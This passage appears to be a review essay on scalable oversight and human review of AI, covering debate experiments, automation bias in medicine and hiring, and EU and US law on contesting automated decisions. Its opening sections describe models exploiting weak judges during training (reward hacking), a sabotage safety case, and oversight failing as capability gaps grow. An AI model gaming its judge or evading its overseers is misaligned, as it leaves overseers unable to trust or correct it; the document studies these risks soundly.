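Researchers proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. Judging is harder in training than in a single test, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller, weaker model as the judge. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, the judge's approval kept rising even as accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and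 raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between unopposed training and training on correct answers.

The critic needed a word limit, however. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

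Debate helps human judges too, though their initial accuracy was low. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate experiment, 41.3 percent of people picked the true statement out of two before the debate and 57.6 percent did afterwards. With a single AI adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

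People started out worse than guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate corrected many of these people, but the whole group still did only modestly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily be due to chance. Groups whose members' votes carried different weights did best, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may be due to chance.

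*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the everyday act of asking a chatbot a question and deciding whether to believe the answer has the structure of consultancy, the format in which judges have done worse than in debate.

### Biased judges and vague questions

Repeating Freivalds's test can make its chance of error as small as necessary. Adding human judges doesn't reduce error this way if they share a bias. If the bias lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40 percent on some question, the majority of 101 judges is right only about 2 percent of the time, and even less often with more judges. Training would tend to push a model toward arguments that exploit such a bias, because they help it win.

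*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human judges have such biases. Two language models argued about a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong early claim that anchored the rest of its argument. Across 369 judges, these techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

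Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and only 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which that side spoke second may have been harder. Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might therefore help, although careful judges may look for it anyway.

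Irving and colleagues expected that debate would work only if judges were good enough, and they did not know whether people were. Biases of a few points don't settle the question, because a truthful debater could overcome them with strong evidence but might not with weak evidence.

The guarantees also need a question with a precise meaning. Mathematicians already have to check that a formal statement matches what they meant, and many ordinary questions have no precise version. If two systems debate whether a company should interview a job applicant, they may disagree about how much a gap in the applicant's career matters. The judge has no single step to test, and the answer may depend on many weak pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, but acknowledge that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

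Success in debate also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The company would have to show that the agent debates well, that good debating means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The experiments with weaker judges mainly provide evidence about whether good debating means honesty, and only for questions with known answers.

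### When the gap becomes extreme

All of these experiments involve moderate differences in ability. Elasky and colleagues recount that Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight game in 2025, including debate, and found that success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that political institutions will fail too if the gap becomes large enough.

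Rost uses the term *cognitive comparability* to mean that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Central bankers know more about interest rates than legislators do, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are partly independent, so if the bank explains its reasoning badly, its leaders may still have to testify and can lose their jobs.

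Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, such as monitoring compliance with treaties, and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. Legislators could not follow its reasons, judge whether its decisions had worked, or tell when to overrule it. All three checks depend on being able to evaluate the system independently, so they would fail together.

Rost concludes that the gap itself would leave four of six requirements for legitimate institutions unmet. Better institutional design might meet two of these by keeping the system within its role and making sure society could cope if it broke down. The other two, giving citizens reasons they can understand and real power to contest decisions, would need new political theory.

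Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough for the ordinary checks to work, so those checks necessarily fail under a radical gap. The substantive question is whether a very large difference in ability must be radical in this sense.

Interactive proofs give the best reason to think that a weaker mind can check a stronger one, because the verifier is far weaker than the prover and can still catch lies. Overseers may therefore not need to follow a system's reasoning if they can make it, or a rival system, reduce a dispute to a step they can test. Rost leaves room for this by suggesting that several systems could check one another and that institutions could restrict a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

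Checking an answer works well when people can state exactly what they want. For example, engineers could check that a proposed schedule for power stations meets demand and overloads no line, even if they could never have found the schedule themselves. Checking works less well when people have to decide what to check. Rost points out that the system may understand better than anyone whether a measure captures what people care about, and may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. Using a rival system as a checker helps only if it doesn't share the first system's errors, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Even a perfect check of the schedule would not give people affected by power cuts a say in whose supply the engineers protect first.

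## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Institutions usually check a machine's output by having an employee accept or overrule it, rather than through a debate or an interactive proof. This helps only if the reviewer notices that a case is doubtful, and either has information the system lacks or judges the same facts better. The reviewer also needs time to examine the case and the authority to overrule the system. A loan officer who has to clear forty files in a morning may approve them all despite knowing enough to spot a bad decision.

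As Meehl warned, people also overrule correct outputs, so a reviewer who greatly improves a mediocre system can make a good one worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of a system's mistakes but spoils 4 percent of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would raise the number correct from 800 to 888 for a mediocre system, but lower it from 950 to 942 for a good one.

### Wrong suggestions in medicine

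Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when their own check would have found an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

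Some of that gap may arise because right suggestions helped, rather than because wrong ones did harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured the harm more directly, because their 259 clinicians also treated some patients without AI. The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. On decisions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw its predictions.

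People defer to bad advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was attributed to an AI.

Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent cutoff in only 67 of 560 assessments. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology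 Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting its error did harm in 12 of them.

The difference may be partly due to who the participants were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. That can't explain the mammography result, since those readers were radiologists. But they saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases, soon after they had come to trust the system, while the lung trial had a wrong prediction in about one of every 44 readings.

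Experience often helps reviewers catch an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent, but had no such effect on very experienced readers. It is less clear that training in the use of AI helps. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received suggestions without them.

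Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

In ordinary practice, it can be hard to tell good judgement from automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged. They rejected fewer later on, perhaps because they had learned when to trust the system or because they had stopped checking.

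### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why good advice helps so little. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probability for each abnormality, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' would have reached 0.88.

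The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. "Error" here means distance from the combined view of five senior radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combine the two opinions. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and in the model that fitted best,

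log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence

The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little influence, which alone would only waste some of its value. The harm came from treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own when both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 60 percent, while the AI, using the same image, puts it at 30. Because 30 percent is above the usual 10, the radiologist takes it as further evidence for the condition and, by the formula, goes up to 67 percent. A radiologist who remembered that the AI's estimate already reflected the same shadow might well have gone down instead. The researchers estimate that radiologists who made this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments.

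AI advice improved radiologists' performance when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and worsened it when the prediction was uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4 percent longer with the advice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly.

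These radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, while those in the mammography experiment followed the AI even when it was obviously wrong. The results are compatible, because a single suggested rating from a system that has just been right ten times is easier to adopt than a probability. They also suggest that telling reviewers to trust the machine less, or more, would not solve the problem, because reviewers need to know when to trust it.

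### Hiring and lending

A reviewer may know about a fault and go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

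Users of the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no preference for either sex, while those who used the generic one tended to favour men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

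Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, behaviour that Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. They had been warned and were free to overrule the AI, but their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, with no reward for equal treatment. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and reviewers can't be expected to catch errors that their employer hasn't defined.

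A better system may make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who assessed applications with a high-quality AI were less careful and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Judges and the ticked box

Judges in Virginia see the result of a risk assessment when they sentence people for nonviolent felonies. If the score is low, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, but the judge can ignore the recommendation. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of these decisions, which Lumbroso discusses in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score.

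The score itself was ten percentage points less likely to classify Black defendants as low-risk than white defendants with the same recommended sentence. Judges' discretion therefore added to the disparity instead of correcting it. The score also counted youth against defendants, but judges countered this by treating young people more leniently. Whether that leniency corrected an error depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young offenders may be more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider them less to blame.

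Stevenson and Doleac's study shows that having a human decide every case does not guarantee equal treatment, though it did not establish that introducing the score had widened the racial gap. It was also hard to see what individual judges were doing. The state counted how often judges complied with its guidelines, but it treated them as compliant whether they followed or ignored the ticked box, so they did not have to give a written reason for either choice.

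Lumbroso proposes that each consequential decision come with a statement of what would have changed it, which someone else could test. A judge might write that a defendant would have received the alternative punishment if a treatment place had been available. Lumbroso concedes that the Virginia study can't show whether such a rule would have reduced the disparity, and that people can also invent reasons after deciding.

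### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary.

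According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54), as the example of the 1,000 outputs would suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision-making, while content creation tasks showed gains, and that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

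The same loss later appeared in a larger and almost entirely separate set of studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). If results follow bell curves of equal width, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it, but better than only about 36 percent of results from the stronger of the two working alone.

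The second comparison rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis, and acknowledge that its agents may have missed or misread some studies. The benchmark is also hard to beat, because researchers can pick the better performer after seeing the results, while a hospital may have to choose in advance.

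In many of these experiments, people worked on a task with AI instead of approving its finished output. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways. A pooled average also can't show whether reviewers catch the few most harmful errors, which is one of the main reasons for having them. A bank might accept slightly worse decisions overall if its reviewers reliably stopped the few that would ruin someone.

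### What explanations do to reviewers

Having a system explain its outputs may not help reviewers who can't tell right ones from wrong ones. Lumbroso recounts a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the results published in August 2026. Explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations help lay users overall if the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time (21 ÷ 34). But reviewers are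 there for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases the explanations made lay people less accurate.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

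The format of the model's explanation matters for experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, had no clear benefit. When the top diagnosis on the list and its justification were both wrong, radiologists still followed that diagnosis 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for step-by-step reasoning.

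Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. Their figures make this uncertain, because radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with almost no explanation also followed it only about 30 percent of the time. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, but the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

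Explanations seem to help people catch errors when they make the output easier to check. Lumbroso describes work by Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) that compared two kinds of explanation. People made better decisions when they were shown similar examples, which let them draw their own comparison, but not when they were shown how much each feature had influenced the AI, which gave them nothing they could verify. With language models, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency.

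Even when reviewers could find an error, the effort involved affects whether they check for it and correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Similarly, a doctor will probably check a cited guideline more often if a link opens the relevant line than if checking requires a library search.

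### Green's objection and the case for better review

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review their output. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, point to the reviewer as a safeguard, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

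The evidence supports Green on policies that only require someone to be present. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have satisfied such a policy even though they passed on the AI's discrimination. But reviewers sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, although it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) concludes that institutions should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

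Defenders of human review can argue that most institutions design it badly. One alternative is selective referral, in which the system withholds doubtful outputs and asks the person to decide. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on half of their clinicians. When the AI withheld its prediction, the clinicians' accuracy was 55 percent, higher than the 50 percent when they saw wrong predictions but lower than the 62 percent without AI.

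Referral also changed the mistakes clinicians made. They gave unnecessary treatment about as often as without AI, but failed to give a needed treatment in 42 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. They may have taken the lack of an AI prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the lack of a prediction did not mean this. This effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used similar tools at work.

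The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would choose less well. The result also complicates Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide cases between radiologists and AI. They estimated radiologists' performance using readings done without AI advice, but a radiologist who knows that the AI has declined a case may read it differently.

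The evidence is better for asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the output. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced overreliance, though people liked and trusted such designs less. In the dermatology study, even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. An initial judgement doesn't fully protect reviewers, since the experts who estimated tumour cells also made one, and they did slightly more harm than good when they changed their minds.

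Reviewers may also do better when they are warned about a particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Some physicians also received a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light would fail on any error that the three models shared.

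An institution could also plant errors in its reviewers' everyday work and count how many they catch. Researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but the trials described here did not test whether such errors keep reviewers alert. They may, since recruiters given the imperfect AI in Dell'Acqua's study took more care. A hospital would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

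Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more careful, they would give an institution the evidence that Walter asks for. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, which is too wide to be much use. If a department's reviewers together catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. The department would also need to count how many correct outputs its reviewers overrule, because reviewers can get a high detection rate by rejecting almost everything.

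## What can a person find out and contest about an automated decision?

A bank can plant errors in files to measure how many its reviewers miss, but an applicant can't learn from this test whether they missed one in hers. Suppose a bank in the European Union refuses a woman a loan. She learns from its letter only that her credit score was too low. A private agency's program calculated the score, and a loan officer with forty files to clear that morning confirmed the refusal.

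Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, could help a person affected by an automated decision. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with their explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 lets them see their data and, if such a decision has been made, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

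The word "solely" is a problem for her because the bank can reply that its loan officer made the decision, and the agency can reply that it only supplied a number.

### When a score counts as a decision

After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court papers as OQ asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the dispute eventually reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

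The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

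The ruling means that a bank can't exempt a score from Article 22 just by having an employee sign the letter. The CJEU also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. But the judges didn't say how closely a bank must follow a score to rely on it "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores presumably meets the test, while one that refuses 60 may not, and an applicant can't see her bank's refusal rate.

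OQ's case then went back to the German court, more than five years after her complaint. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception covered the scoring, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using that exception.

### What counts as an explanation

A second case concerned what an agency has to tell the people it assesses. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

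An expert appointed by a Vienna court said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency can't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

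Suppose an agency starts everyone at 560 points, adds 20 for each year at the current address and subtracts 40 for each recent late payment. The bank requires 600. The applicant has lived at her address for three years and has one late payment, so she scores 560 + 60 − 40 = 580. The agency could truthfully tell her that one more year at her address would have been enough, or that she would have scored 620 without the late payment. If the late payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, only the second explanation helps her contest the refusal. If the agency may choose which change to mention, it can therefore comply without telling her what she needs to know, though she can ask for her data and look for the false entry herself.

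Engineers can also produce this kind of explanation for a trained network by rerunning the network on altered copies of her file, so the ruling doesn't prohibit opaque models. But she would learn only what would have changed the score, not why the model treats a year at an address as a sign of reliability.

She also can't easily check whether an explanation is true. CK had received one that didn't fit the result. When an agency claims that the information is a trade secret or includes other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. An official who sees the formula can compare it with the explanation, if they have the skills.

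### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The evidence on whether reviewers with these powers catch errors is mixed.

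These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would follow weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the standards and only one finished standard, on quality management.

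Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. RGPD's *Article 86* covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so the refused applicant could use it even if the loan officer had weighed the score carefully. She could demand the explanation from the bank rather than the agency. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

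Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. The Council of the EU text also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.) It isn't obvious whether a bank changes its network's design by retraining it every year on new sales and repayment records. Until courts settle these points, the applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

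### American courts after *Loomis*

The leading case in the United States is that of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors charged over a 2013 drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high-risk COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, because he couldn't challenge a formula that the company behind COMPAS kept secret.

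The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine a sentence. It also required written warnings, including one that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

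By checking the inputs, he could find a conviction that wasn't his, but not a badly chosen weight. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Europeans gain Article 22 rights when a score is decisive, whereas Wisconsin judges may use a secret score as long as it isn't decisive. In both places, someone whose score tipped a close decision may struggle to show how much it counted.

Some later courts have demanded more. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston's teachers bring a due process claim against their school district, which used a company's secret formula to rate them and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers could not check whether their scores were right. The district later settled. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence. The experts had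 to keep the code confidential, which protected the company's secret while still allowing the defense to challenge the program.

These rulings concern governments, but a bank refused the applicant. If she lived in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to the specific reasons for the refusal. Congress passed the law in 1974, long before lenders used neural networks, and it makes no exception for decisions made by computer.

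### Robodebt

A right to contest a decision helps one person at a time, but a faulty program can make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. The amount people were owed depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's earnings.

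A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half. Robodebt averaged that income over the whole year, so it counted A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. Officials used to follow up such mismatches by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, they left people to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years before.

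When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The fault was simple enough for anyone who could divide by 26 to understand, and some people contested their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of the ruling. The notices continued until a case reached the Federal Court in 2019. An explanation and a right of appeal were enough to correct individual debts, but officials could ignore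 the implications for all the others.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases that relied on Horizon.

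A change in the law in 2000 made it harder for defendants in England and Wales to challenge computer evidence. Before then, anyone who wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, advised that it served no useful purpose. Courts then applied an older presumption that machines were working properly, so the prosecution had to prove a computer was reliable only if the defendant could first point to a reason for doubt.

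Subpostmasters couldn't easily contest Horizon's figures, because Fujitsu held the records of the system's known errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that the system was at fault, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

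People had written every line of Horizon's code, and its engineers could investigate a fault, but the subpostmasters could not make the engineers show what they had found. The presumption made this worse by treating a system with millions of transactions and many software updates much like a clock or a speedometer, whose faults are usually easier to notice.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. A new rule would have to distinguish systems like Horizon from the many ordinary devices that produce evidence. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone that recorded a text message, trials would take longer, usually without becoming fairer. A possible compromise is to require prosecutors to disclose a system's error records, updates and audits before relying on it. Defendants would then have a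 chance to find a reason to doubt the system, which the presumption requires them to give.

### Does authority have to give reasons?

Officials could have explained how Robodebt calculated a debt, and Fujitsu's engineers could have explained many of Horizon's errors. But perhaps nobody can explain an output of a large trained network, even if they want to. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an institution may still use such a network to make decisions about people.

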